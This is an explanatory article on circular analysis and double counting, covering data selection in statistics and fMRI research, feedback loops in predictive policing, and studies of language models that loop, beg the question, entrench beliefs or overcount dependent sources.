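Suppose an analyst wants to predict a bakery's daily sales. She has the sales for 20 days and 100 columns of random numbers that somebody has mislabelled as useful measurements. She calculates how strongly each column correlates with sales and picks the column with the strongest correlation.

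For each column she can calculate a *p-value*, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the column has nothing to do with sales. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. About five of the 100 columns will pass by chance, and the probability that at least one does is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.994.$$

The best column will typically have a correlation with sales of about 0.58, positive or negative, and a p-value of about 0.007. She chose that column because it matched sales on those 20 days, so the match is almost no evidence about the next 20. The same correlation would be impressive if she had chosen the column before she saw the sales.

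Neuroscientists use the terms circular analysis and double dipping for using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, ran common methods of analysing brain data on pure noise and obtained false effects. The error can also occur when the second test differs from the one that selected the data. In a simulation described by MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, researchers selected a brain region because it responded more in condition A than in condition D. The same data then showed a significant difference between A and B, although the simulation had set that difference to zero. The false difference disappeared when they selected the region with independent data.

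The bakery's analyst has two good ways to check her result. The first is to keep some data out of the selection, for example by recording another 20 days of sales and testing only the column she has already picked. If that column is noise, its correlation in the new data will average zero and will pass as significant only 5 percent of the time. This check works only once, because if the column fails and she tries others on the same new days, she is selecting again.

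She can also run her whole method on random data. She shuffles the sales figures among the 20 days, which destroys any real relation, and then searches all 100 columns for the best one. After 1,000 shuffles, she can see how strong the best correlation tends to be by chance. About half of the shuffles will produce a correlation of 0.58 or more, so her result is unremarkable. She must repeat the search in every shuffle, because testing only her chosen column would give her the misleading 0.007 again.

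Shuffling uses all the data but shows only whether the result could be due to chance. Testing on held-out data also gives a fair estimate of how strong the relation is.

The random data must preserve any pattern the analyst already knows about. Suppose one column is a real count of cars in the market square, and both cars and sales peak on Saturdays. Ordinary shuffling removes the weekly pattern from the sales, so the car count will match the real sales better than the shuffled ones, and the analyst may report a discovery when she has only found that Saturdays are busy. To keep the pattern, she should swap Saturdays only with other Saturdays. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, argues that many brain studies make this mistake by testing new hypotheses without accounting for established facts. By his own estimate, it has affected more than 3,000 studies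 in a decade, which The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, gives as over half of the papers in that field.

### The dispute over brain scans

Researchers have argued about how much harm circular analysis does. The best-known dispute concerns functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses blood flow to measure brain activity in tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels. Some studies found correlations above 0.8 between activity in part of the brain and a personality trait.

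Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, thought these numbers were too high to be true. Measurement noise limits how strongly two measures can correlate. They put the reliability of personality questionnaires at about 0.8 and that of fMRI measurements at about 0.7, on a scale where 1 means no noise. Even a perfect relation would then produce an average correlation of only $\sqrt{0.8\times0.7}$, or about 0.75.

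Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 brain-imaging articles how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 answered. In 28 cases, the researchers had searched for voxels whose activity correlated with a trait, then reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. Most of the highest correlations came from these studies. Vul and colleagues concluded that the reported numbers in half of the studies "mean almost nothing".

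To show how noise could produce such results, they simulated 1,000 experiments, each with random data for 10 people and 10,000 voxels. They kept the voxels whose correlation with the imaginary trait passed a significance threshold and averaged their activity. The average correlated very strongly with the trait, because averaging cancels the noise that differs between voxels and keeps the chance match for which they were selected. With the same method, they searched 3,315 New York stocks and found a set with a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island over ten trading days.

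Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, replied that the studies had not tested anything twice. They argued that a scan of the whole brain tests every voxel once and is a valid way to find regions related to a trait, and that the correlation researchers then plot for a region only describes what the scan found. Their simulation indicated that studies of typical size would rarely produce large correlations from noise alone. They accepted that the plotted correlations were biased upwards, but calculated from Vul and colleagues' data that the bias was only about 0.12. They also disputed the assumptions behind the 0.75 limit.

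The data were also in dispute. A critic quoted by the British Psychological Society said the analysis left out about 50 correlations, almost all of which went against its conclusion. The published article credits Lieberman and his co-authors with pointing out omissions in an earlier draft, and says it has corrected them.

The bakery example shows how both sides can be partly right, since a strict search can find a real relation and still badly overestimate its size. The analyst could allow for her 100 attempts by requiring a p-value below 0.05/100, or 0.0005. A column of noise would rarely pass, so a column that did would probably have a real relation with sales. But with only 20 days of data, a column needs a measured correlation of at least 0.71 to pass. If its true correlation is 0.3, it can pass only when chance raises the measured correlation to more than twice that.

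This supports Lieberman and his co-authors on detection, provided the threshold properly allows for the number of voxels. In their later reply, Vul and colleagues distinguished the inflated correlations from a second error, setting that threshold wrongly. Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back* described the second error as far more serious, but reported only two papers known to have made it.

Vul and colleagues have the better argument about the size of the bias. The figure of 0.12 comes from comparing circular studies with independent ones, and the correlations in the independent studies are probably inflated too. Those studies had such small samples that a correlation well below 0.5 would often not have been significant, and journals mostly publish significant results. The true bias could therefore be larger than 0.12.

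Both problems were common at the time. The Transmitter's *Flawed figures* cites a count by Chris Baker, one of Kriegeskorte's co-authors, in which at least 57 of 134 fMRI studies from leading journals in one year drew conclusions from circularly selected data. Vul and colleagues recommended selecting voxels with half of the scanning sessions and measuring the correlation with the other half. This removes the noise that differs between sessions. But both halves come from the same few people, so only a study of new people will reveal whether the original group is unusual in a lasting way.

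### Patrols that follow their own records

Held-out data also don't help when an earlier estimate determined which data were collected. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied this problem in software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. In an earlier simulation, Kristian Lum and William Isaac had applied the method behind PredPol, a commercial program of this kind, to drug crime in Oakland. The method kept sending patrols back to the same neighbourhoods, regardless of the true crime rates.

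Ensign and colleagues modelled the problem with an urn. It holds one red ball for each recorded crime in neighbourhood A and one black ball for each in neighbourhood B. Every day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the neighbourhood of that colour, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. They learn nothing that day about crime in the other neighbourhood.

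Suppose an officer has a 10 percent chance per day of finding a crime in either of two places, A and B, but past policing has left 90 crime records from A and 10 from B. Each day, the officer is sent to one of the two places at random, with odds proportional to the number of records from each. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer will on average spend 900 days in A and find 90 crimes there, and spend 100 days in B and find 10. So 90 percent of the new records will come from A, as predicted from the old ones. If the police held out half of the new records as a test, that half would also match the prediction. As the records accumulate, a statistician who treats them as independent will become more certain that 90 percent of crime happens in A.

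If the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the urn's final mixture depends only on its starting contents and chance. If it starts with one ball for each neighbourhood, every final split is equally likely.

When the crime rates differ, the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets nearly all the patrols. If the rate is 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, B should get 52.4 percent of patrols, its share of the crime. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share of the balls in the urn instead approaches 100 percent. On average, a patrol in B adds slightly more balls than a patrol in A, and those balls bring more patrols to B.

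The proof assumes an unlimited number of days. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B's share will reach 90 percent only after trillions of recorded crimes. When rates are this close, the imbalance a real department starts with is a greater concern.

Larger differences and a shorter memory speed up the process. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with Oakland data for two neighbourhoods that had 609 and 379 past incidents. They estimated 3.69 and 2.82 new drug-use incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1 percent chance of removal each round because PredPol also gives less weight to old records. In the 1,000-day simulations, all patrols eventually went to the first neighbourhood, whose correct share was 56.7 percent.

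Their correction discards a larger share of the records from places that the police visit more often. When an officer finds a crime, the police draw a second ball and record the crime only if the two colours differ. If 90 percent of the balls are red, the colour for A, they keep 10 percent of the crimes found in A and 90 percent of those found in B. With equal crime rates, new records arrive from A and B at the same rate, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The urn therefore moves towards an even split. With unequal crime rates, it moves towards their true ratio.

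The disadvantage is that the police throw away most of their data. With patrols split 90 to 10 and equal crime rates, they keep only 18 percent of the crimes they find. They could instead keep every record and count each one as 1 divided by the probability of a patrol in that neighbourhood, a method that survey researchers have used since the 1950s.

Dividing the number of crimes found by the number of visits is also a simple test for the loop. In the first example, the police found 90 crimes in 900 visits to A and 10 in 100 visits to B. Judging by the counts alone, A seems to have nine times as much crime as B, but the rate per visit is 10 percent in both.

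The correction also worked on the PredPol method. Ensign and colleagues left the program unchanged but filtered the records before it received them, and simulated a year of patrols 300 times. Without the filter, the predictions varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the correct rates. With the filter, they were still noisy but centered on the correct rates.

### Does the model describe real police departments?

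The urn's extreme result depends on all records coming from patrols. But residents also report many crimes, and can do so whether or not an officer is nearby. These reports reduce $g$ in the earlier feedback equation, the fraction of the estimate that returns as data. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for the mixed case, in which the loop still adds an error but not a runaway error. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight and both reflect the true crime rates, the first Oakland neighbourhood gets 59.9 percent of patrols instead of the correct 56.7. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 percent, B gets 53.6 percent instead of 52.4.

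The risk therefore depends on the type of crime. Police learn of most drug offences by looking for them, so those records largely reflect where they patrol. Burglary records come mainly from victims' reports, so a program that uses only burglary records has a much weaker feedback loop.

But victims' reports are also biased, because people in some areas are less likely to call the police. Suppose two areas each have 100 burglaries a month, but victims report 80 of them in one area and 40 in the other. A program that uses only these reports will send two thirds of the patrols to the first area, although both have the same amount of crime. Dividing by the number of patrols can't account for crimes that nobody reported, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail if reported and discovered crimes don't follow the true rates.

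The urn model also assumes that patrols observe crime without preventing it. If patrols deter crime, records from a heavily patrolled area could fall and the program could send officers elsewhere, which would weaken the loop. The model has only two neighbourhoods and counts every crime alike, whereas a real program may use other information.

Ensign and colleagues tested their correction only in simulations. A trial with real patrols could compare days when officers follow an algorithm with days when they follow maps drawn by crime analysts, but such a trial could easily miss the feedback loop.

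If officers made similar arrests on both kinds of day, that would suggest only that the algorithm was no more biased than the maps. Analysts who work from police records would pass on any bias in those records, just as the algorithm would. Adjusting the results for recorded crime wouldn't help, because that adjustment would use the same records. A direct test would send a small share of patrols to places chosen at random and compare what they find with the algorithm's predictions.

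A system that sees only the results of its own decisions must make some of those decisions at random. Ensign and colleagues mention hiring, where a firm learns how well people perform only if it employs them. If the firm has hired a few applicants of a certain kind, it can give those cases more weight. If it has never hired any, it has no records to reweight, and its low opinion of them stays untested.

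## Do language models reason in circles?

A language model that reasons in writing reads its earlier sentences as it writes new ones, much as a patrol program works from records that its own decisions helped to produce. Researchers use "circular reasoning" both for a model that repeats itself without finishing and for a model that assumes the conclusion it is supposed to prove. A model's first opinion can also influence the reasoning that should test it, which is closer to double counting. All of this can happen within a single answer, before the model stores it or passes it on.

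### Getting stuck

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied models that get stuck. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three of the tasks are long calculations, such as finding a square root to up to 500 digits. The other four involve long chains of steps that depend on earlier ones, as in planning a path or working out which of several speakers are telling the truth. The instructions required the models to write out every step.

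Some models fell into numerical loops, repeating the same digits, and others fell into statement loops, repeating whole sentences. The table gives the lowest and highest rates in each group. Base models are trained only to continue text, instruction-tuned models are also trained to follow requests, and reasoning models are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

| Type of model | Statement loops | All loops |
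|---|---|---|
| Open reasoning models | 4–45% | 15–62% |
| Open base models | 0–2% | 16–22% |
| Open instruction-tuned models | 0–3% | 18–25% |
| Models on company servers | 0–5% | 5–23% |

Statement loops are thus mainly a problem of open reasoning models, while numerical loops occur in every group. Larger models didn't necessarily loop less. One DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters looped on 15 percent of the problems, and another with 32 billion looped on 50 percent. Duan and colleagues chose tasks that provoke loops, so these rates are much higher than in ordinary use. No model looped on more than 10 percent of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition.

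A model starts to repeat its meaning before it repeats its words. Duan and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity over each sentence it wrote and used these averages to sort the sentences into 200 clusters. Shortly before the model got stuck repeating the same statements, its wording still varied, but its sentences kept returning to the same few clusters. Many of them began with "But" or "Wait", as the model failed to solve the problem and tried again in much the same way. Once exact repetition starts, it is almost certain to continue, because the model gives a lot of weight to the most recent text.

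The early signs make a warning possible. A simple classifier gives each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$, which is higher when the model's internal activity resembles a loop. A single high score means little, so the detector keeps a running total:

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r).$$

Here $r$ is the average score in normal reasoning. The total stays near zero while scores are normal and climbs when they stay high. The detector raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold for several sentences in a row. This is the cumulative-sum test, which engineers also use to detect drift in a process. Across eight models, the detector caught 64 to 76 percent of statement loops before the repetition began, on average about 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal answers.

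That is too many false alarms for everyday use, because loops are rarer in practice than in the test set, where about half the answers looped. On a set of graduate-level questions, one small DeepSeek model fell into statement loops 6 percent of the time. If the detector performed as it did for this model on LoopBench, catching 74 percent of loops and wrongly flagging 24 percent of other answers, only about one alarm in six would be correct.

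Even a perfect version of this detector would find only stuck models, not arguments that assume their conclusions. A stuck model often reaches no conclusion, so it wastes computing time but doesn't make anyone overconfident. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may loop less.

Counting cycles in finished proofs doesn't solve this problem either. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found cycles in 64 of 154 proofs by Mistral's Magistral, 16 of 138 by Claude Opus 4.1 and 1 of 114 by GPT-5. It treats these counts as a rough measure of duplicated steps. A proof that goes from A to B to C, returns to B and then reaches D is longer than necessary, but it remains sound without the detour. If C were the only support for B, however, removing the detour would leave B unsupported.

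### Assuming what has to be proved

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) illustrates circular reasoning with a very short invented proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The proof assumes that the root is irrational, which means it isn't a fraction of two whole numbers, and then concludes that the root is irrational because it isn't such a fraction.

Sound proofs can also begin with an assumption about the conclusion, so a program can't find circular ones by looking for that. The standard proof assumes that the root is a fraction and derives a contradiction. Proofs by induction look even more circular, because they assume a claim for some number $n$ to prove it for $n+1$. They are sound because each case rests on a smaller one, down to a first case that is proved separately.

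Mahdavi and colleagues asked seven evaluators with olympiad or doctoral-level training to grade five models' solutions to 455 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists of 2009 to 2023. The best model, DeepSeek R1, got 3.8 percent fully right. The evaluators also sorted the faults in the other solutions into six types, including begging the question. Begging the question was more common in geometry than in other subjects, but the most frequent fault in four of the five models was inventing false facts.

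One solution labelled as begging the question concerned a polynomial $P(x,y,z)$ that doesn't change under three substitutions, such as replacing $z$ with $xy-z$. The task was to prove that $P$ can be written as a polynomial in the single quantity

$$t=x^2+y^2+z^2-xyz.$$

The model correctly checked that $t$ doesn't change under the three substitutions either. It then concluded that $P$ depends only on $t$, which was the claim it had to prove. But the check proves only the converse, that every polynomial in $t$ has the required property.

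A simpler example shows why the converse isn't enough. The expression $x^4$ doesn't change when $-x$ replaces $x$, but neither does $x^2$, which isn't a polynomial in $x^4$. The model's reasoning would have "proved" just as easily that every polynomial with this property is a polynomial in $x^4$. Like Roxanne's comparison of her fuel gauge with itself, it would have given the same result whether the claim was true or false.

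Whether this solution is circular is partly a matter of judgement. One grader may think it assumes its conclusion as an unstated premise, while another may think it contains a step that doesn't follow. Rates of circular reasoning are therefore hard to compare across studies unless the graders use the same definition.

The olympiad scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs with results for some models from 2026, found that GPT-5.4 offered useful insights in about 60 percent of its attempts. Logical errors were still the most common mistake, and appeared in 40 percent of the responses from Claude Opus 4.6. That category also includes unfounded assumptions and false implications, so 40 percent is not the rate of circular proofs. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares human and model graders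 of university-level proofs, cites a 2025 study that named circular reasoning as one of the two main weaknesses of leading reasoning models.

Models have also been poor at recognising such faults. When Mahdavi and colleagues asked the models to judge solutions, DeepSeek R1 accepted 48 percent of the correct ones and 43 percent of the wrong ones. OpenAI's o1 accepted 31 percent of the correct ones and 39 percent of the wrong ones. When shown pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, the models picked the correct one between 46 and 57 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. These figures combine all six types of fault.

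More recent judges can find a flaw and still give it too little weight. *QEDBENCH* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro noticed that a proof about a graph left out an essential assumption, an omission for which a human expert had taken off half the marks. But the paper also reports that model judges tend to treat a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements" and give generous partial credit despite such flaws. This is a particular problem with circular proofs. Every line in the proof about the square root of 2 is true, so a judge that adds up true statements could give it high marks even though it establishes nothing.

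### Checking each step against its premises

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that after one wrong intermediate claim, every later step of a proof can be valid while the proof as a whole is unsound. Checking a proof therefore requires knowing which steps depend on which. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) use a language model to identify these dependencies before the steps are checked.

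For each step, the model lists as premises only the earlier steps needed to verify it. A model then checks the step's calculation in isolation and whether the step follows from its premises. Finally, a depth-first search finds steps that are correct in themselves but depend on a faulty step. Mukherjee and colleagues call these accumulation errors.

Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, drops 8 rolls and packs the rest in pairs. A model writes four steps:

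1. There are 6 × 12 = 72 rolls.
2. After the accident, 72 − 8 = 54 rolls remain.
3. These fill 54 ÷ 2 = 27 bags.
4. At 300 grams each, the 6 trays weigh 1.8 kilograms.

Step 2 contains the mistake, since 64 rolls remain. Step 3 divides correctly but uses the wrong number from step 2, so it is an accumulation error. Step 4 uses only facts from the problem, so it is still correct. Earlier methods often discarded everything after the first mistake, including correct steps like step 4.

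Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on solutions to school and competition problems. On the school problems, GPT-4o found 94 percent of the premises, and 86 percent of the premises it listed were correct. On harder competition problems, those figures fell to 90 and 69 percent. Checking each step against only its premises was 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate at identifying errors than giving the checker the whole solution. This may be partly because models make more mistakes when a problem contains irrelevant text.

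Missing a premise does more harm than listing an unnecessary one, because without it the checker may be unable to verify a good step. The open model Llama 3.1 70B found 97 percent of premises on the competition problems, but at that rate it would find every link in a solution with 20 links between steps only about half the time, if its misses were independent.

Asking about each pair of steps separately can find more of the links between them. On one group of solutions, this raised the share of premises that GPT-4o found from 94 to 99 percent, but the share of its listed premises that were correct fell from 89 to 75 percent. A 20-step solution also takes 190 questions, one for each pair, compared with 20 when the model lists all the premises of a step at once.

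The method can miss circular proofs because it allows only earlier steps as premises, so its graph can never contain a loop. In the proof about the square root of 2, "the root is irrational" would appear as a first step with no premises. That step is true, so it could pass the check in isolation, and the later steps follow from it.

A checker can close this gap by requiring every step without premises to come from the problem itself or from an established theorem. The laboratory program needed the same test for well-founded support in the case of the thawed freezer. The polynomial proof would not need this rule, because its last step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. A checker should reject that step if it is good enough at mathematics to detect the error.

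Proof assistants such as Lean enforce the stricter standard by accepting a theorem only if it follows from axioms, stated hypotheses and results already proved. Somebody still has to translate the problem from ordinary language, which Mukherjee and colleagues describe as challenging. A bad translation could put the conclusion among the hypotheses, and the program would then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

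### Circles that models take for contradictions

Models can also find fault with a circle that is harmless. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, gives this example:

- A: B is true.
- B: C is false.
- C: A is false and B is true.

These statements are circular, since none can be evaluated without first evaluating another, but they have exactly one consistent solution. If C is true, B must be false, but C also requires B to be true, which is a contradiction. So C is false, which makes B true and therefore A true. This solution is consistent because C's claim is false when A is true.

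The acceptance procedure from the laboratory example would accept none of these statements, because it has no observation to start from. That is the right result when the question is whether the statements support one another. Inferring that they contradict one another would be a mistake, one that Bae found language models often make.

Bae gave four open models 56 circular systems of statements, each with exactly one solution. He also made a non-circular twin of each system by replacing some of the references with their values in the solution, "true" or "false". The twin had the same answer and nearly the same wording, but a reader could solve it step by step. The models had to say whether a given statement was true, false or undetermined, or whether the whole system was inconsistent.

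The models called the circular systems inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than they did the twins. The difference was 57 points for Gemma-2-9B and 44 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 12 for each of the other two models, and for one of those it could have been chance. The models answered 32 percent of the circular systems correctly and 72 percent of the twins.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the effect. Bae also rewrote each circular system as an equivalent list of constraints, without statements that refer to one another's truth. The models did even worse on these, getting only 18 percent right, but called them inconsistent 36 percentage points less often than the circular systems. Unusual wording doesn't explain the effect either, because the difference remained when Bae compared the circular systems with non-circular ones whose text each model could predict equally well.

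Rewriting the rules as constraints is a poor remedy if the model still has to solve them, because it reduced true reports of contradiction as well as false ones. On systems that had no solution, correct reports of contradiction fell from 64 to 16 percent. Bae suggests passing the constraints to a separate solver, which would suit sets of rules or policies that refer to one another.

When Bae reran 256 of the problems one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 got the same answer as before, although the difference between circular systems and their twins remained. He tested four fairly small open models, none of which specialise in long reasoning. The most accurate, Qwen3-VL-8B, was one of the two with the smallest effect, so the problem may be less serious in stronger models.

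### A first opinion that steers the rest

A model can also give its first opinion too much weight without repeating itself or assuming its conclusion. The citizen of Freedonia did this when she counted her three clues again whenever she met an objection. The error is hard to detect in a single answer, because the model may have become more confident because of good arguments, but there is a useful test that compares many answers.

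The test depends on a property of rational belief. Take the river road again, with its 20 percent chance of a flood, and suppose that a passing driver posts a warning 80 percent of the time if it is flooded and 20 percent of the time if it is dry. A warning will then appear with probability 0.32 and raise the chance of a flood to 50 percent, as before. Otherwise, the silence will lower it to 5.9 percent. On average, the later belief is

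$$0.32\times 50\%+0.68\times 5.9\%\approx 20\%,$$

which is the belief the assistant started with. Evidence can move a belief a long way, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the average move in advance. Someone who expects to be more confident after an hour's thought should already be more confident now. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used this property to test six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models reasoned step by step about future events, disputed opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability to the claim at the start and after each step.

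If $b$ is the probability before a step and $\Delta b$ is the change, the test fits a straight line to the results:

$$\Delta b=\beta_0+\beta_1 b+\text{error}.$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that claims that initially seem likely tend to gain more probability, or lose less, than claims that initially seem unlikely. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

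They combined the six models, three kinds of question and three system prompts into 54 set-ups for step-by-step reasoning. The score was positive in 51 of them. One prompt told the model to consider that it might be wrong, and another told it to argue only for its existing belief. The average scores over the six models were:

| System prompt | Forecasts | Disputed opinions | Paper acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
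| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Consider being wrong | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Argue only for existing belief | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

A score of 0.10 applies to each step, so the error compounds. For beliefs near 50 percent, a model would score about 0.10 if it counted a tenth of its current log-odds again at every step. After five such steps, its starting opinion would have 1.6 times its proper weight, and a belief that began at 70 percent would have reached about 80 percent without any new evidence.

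Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong reduced the score for forecasts but made almost no difference elsewhere. He and colleagues also had each model debate a copy of itself. They concluded that debate reduces entrenchment overall, and none of the debate scores for forecasts differed significantly from zero. But debate does not reduce entrenchment reliably, since for paper acceptance the score was higher with debate than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning in 13 of the 18 set-ups.

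The three negative scores suggest a problem with the test. All three came from paper acceptance when the prompt was to argue only for the existing belief, where the score should have been highest. The one-sided reasoning may have pushed nearly every paper towards the same verdict. Papers that started with a high probability of acceptance would then fall furthest, making the slope negative even though the reasoning is badly biased.

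Other faults leave the slope at zero. A model that never updates its probabilities always has $\Delta b=0$, so it gets a perfect score however much evidence it ignores. A model that adds 5 points to every probability also has a slope of zero, because the addition appears only in $\beta_0$. Opposite errors on different questions can also cancel out. Interpreting the score therefore also requires looking at $\beta_0$, the typical size of the changes and the model's accuracy.

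A positive score doesn't prove entrenchment either. If claims that a model first puts at 70 percent turn out to be true 80 percent of the time, the model started too cautiously, and moving up to 80 percent is an improvement. Because the change is predictable, the starting and later beliefs can't both be well calibrated, but you need the outcomes to tell which is wrong.

For forecasts, where the outcomes were available, set-ups with scores further from zero tended to have less accurate final probabilities. With step-by-step reasoning, a score of about 0.04 went with forecasts slightly worse than answering "50 percent" every time. This makes the harmful explanation more likely, but it is a correlation across set-ups, and a weak forecaster might have both problems for some other reason. He et al. found no such relation for paper acceptance, which they attribute to inconsistency in the conference's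 decisions.

The belief scores are another weak point. GPT-4o was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the scores may partly reflect how persuasive it found the reasoning. Two human evaluators agreed with GPT-4o fairly well, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but they rated only about 20 problems each. Three other models rated far more problems, and their correlations with GPT-4o were about 0.75 to 0.78. But these models may make the same mistakes as GPT-4o, as Kohli's judges did with one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

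He and colleagues studied how models respond to their own reasoning, but not to new evidence the models have looked up. They also included only one reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, which showed significantly less entrenchment than the others.

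## Do language models count dependent sources as independent?

A clinical trial often produces several papers, starting with a main report. Later papers may cover side effects, a longer follow-up period or one group of patients. All the papers describe the same trial, so they share an evidence root even though their titles, dates and text differ. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical research, therefore recommends linking all the papers from a study and treating the study as the unit. A language model that answers medical questions from a set of papers needs to do the same.

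### Two papers from one trial

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether language models count dependent sources as independent. One case uses the claim that people have fewer migraines on the drug erenumab than on a placebo. The model starts with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then had two papers they could add: a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial, ARISE.

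OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did two tasks in separate calls, so that its answer to one could not affect the other. In the recognition task, it received both extra papers and had to choose the one that added independent evidence. It chose ARISE in all ten calls, five with each paper listed first. In the assessment task, it received the STRIVE report and the later STRIVE analysis and had to judge how well they supported the claim together. It marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five calls.

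Two other cases, about treatments for asthma and kidney disease, gave the same counts. Plain repetition didn't cause the error. In 45 control calls that added either an exact copy or nothing, GPT-5.5 always treated the evidence as duplicated or unchanged. Removing identical documents would therefore not have prevented the error.

A difference between the two prompts may explain much of the gap. The recognition prompt defined independent evidence as coming from a different study, trial or group of participants, and ruled out a second paper from the same study. The assessment prompt had no such definition, so GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent" to mean "separately published". A follow-up test on the kidney case supports this explanation. When Krishna and colleagues added the general rule to the assessment prompt, or stated how the two papers were related, GPT-5.5 avoided the error in all five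 calls and still gave full credit to the separate trial. But the same additions made no difference to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, so the missing definition can't fully explain the error in every model.

In two later cases, on HIV treatment and lung cancer, the researchers told the models to group papers by trial before judging the claim. GPT-5.5 over-credited the second paper in four of five calls without this instruction and in none of five with it, and it still credited the separate trial in every call. The instruction fixed the error for Ministral-3-8B in the lung cancer case, but Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B still made it every time. The new prompt also showed trial identifiers and stated the rule about papers from the same study, so the experiment can't show which of these changes helped.

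These results rest on very few cases. Most of the study's 14 cases test other faults, such as applying a result to the wrong patients, and only five isolate the effect of a shared trial. Repeated calls with the same papers show how stable an answer is but don't add cases. Treating GPT-5.5's 15 errors in 15 calls as 15 separate findings would be double counting, since they come from three sets of papers.

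The results for the open models also have gaps, because Krishna and colleagues rejected any answer that broke the required format or misquoted a paper. Each model had 550 planned calls. All of GPT-5.5's answers were usable, but each of the other models gave only 395 to 480 usable answers. In the asthma case, for instance, Qwen3-4B chose the independent trial all ten times, but all five of its answers to the assessment task were unusable.

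The main measure was a yes-or-no label for independent corroboration, which doesn't measure how much the second paper raised the model's confidence. Some increase could be justified, since a later analysis can add detail about the trial. Measuring overcounting requires cases where the correct probability is known.

### Cases with an exact answer

Tengfei Shao, Asma Rezaei and Ali Reza Kamali built test cases for *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, each with a yes-or-no question and a prior of 25, 50 or 75 percent. Two sources independently form a view of the answer, and each issues three reports, any of which may misstate that view. In every case, each report has a 65 percent chance of being right. The experiment varies whether errors arise in a source's view, which all three of its reports inherit, or in the individual reports.

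| Dependence | Source is right | Report garbles the source's view | Worth of three agreeing reports from one source | Correct posterior if all six say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3.00 independent reports | 97.6% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.70 | 89.2% |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.27 | 82.9% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.00 | 77.5% |

The last column assumes even starting odds. Dependence here is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At 0, the source is never wrong and errors arise separately in each report, so all six reports are independent. At 1, every report accurately repeats what the source thinks.

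To find the worth of three "yes" reports when the dependence is 0.3, start with the source's view. If the source thinks yes, it issues three "yes" reports with probability 0.801³, or 0.514. If it thinks no, all three come out garbled with probability 0.199³, or 0.008. The source itself is right 74.9 percent of the time, so the reports have these probabilities when the true answer is yes and when it is no:

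$$0.749\times0.514+0.251\times0.008=0.387,$$

$$0.251\times0.514+0.749\times0.008=0.135.$$

The likelihood ratio is 0.387/0.135, or 2.87, compared with 1.86 for one report and 6.41 for three independent reports combined. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratios of the two sources gives the exact posterior odds for the whole case.

Shao and colleagues gave the models everything they needed for this calculation, including all the probabilities and which reports came from which source, so a model that gave the wrong posterior had weighed the evidence wrongly. They used 2,976 cases, 744 at each level of dependence.

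Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, both running at a low reasoning setting, were almost always within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact posterior (2,974 and 2,975 cases, respectively). Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model running with thinking off, gave agreeing sources too much weight at every level. It treated three copies as about 2.9 independent reports when they were worth 1. It also treated three independent reports as about 3.9, so it overvalued agreement in general as well as missing the dependence. These weights come from a formula that fit Haiku's answers only loosely.

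GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, ran without reasoning, and its main problem was undercounting. More than half of its answers repeated the prior. Two open models answered a slightly different prompt. Qwen2.5-32B gave three copies the weight of 3.4 independent reports, and Gemma-3-27B gave them the weight of 5.5.

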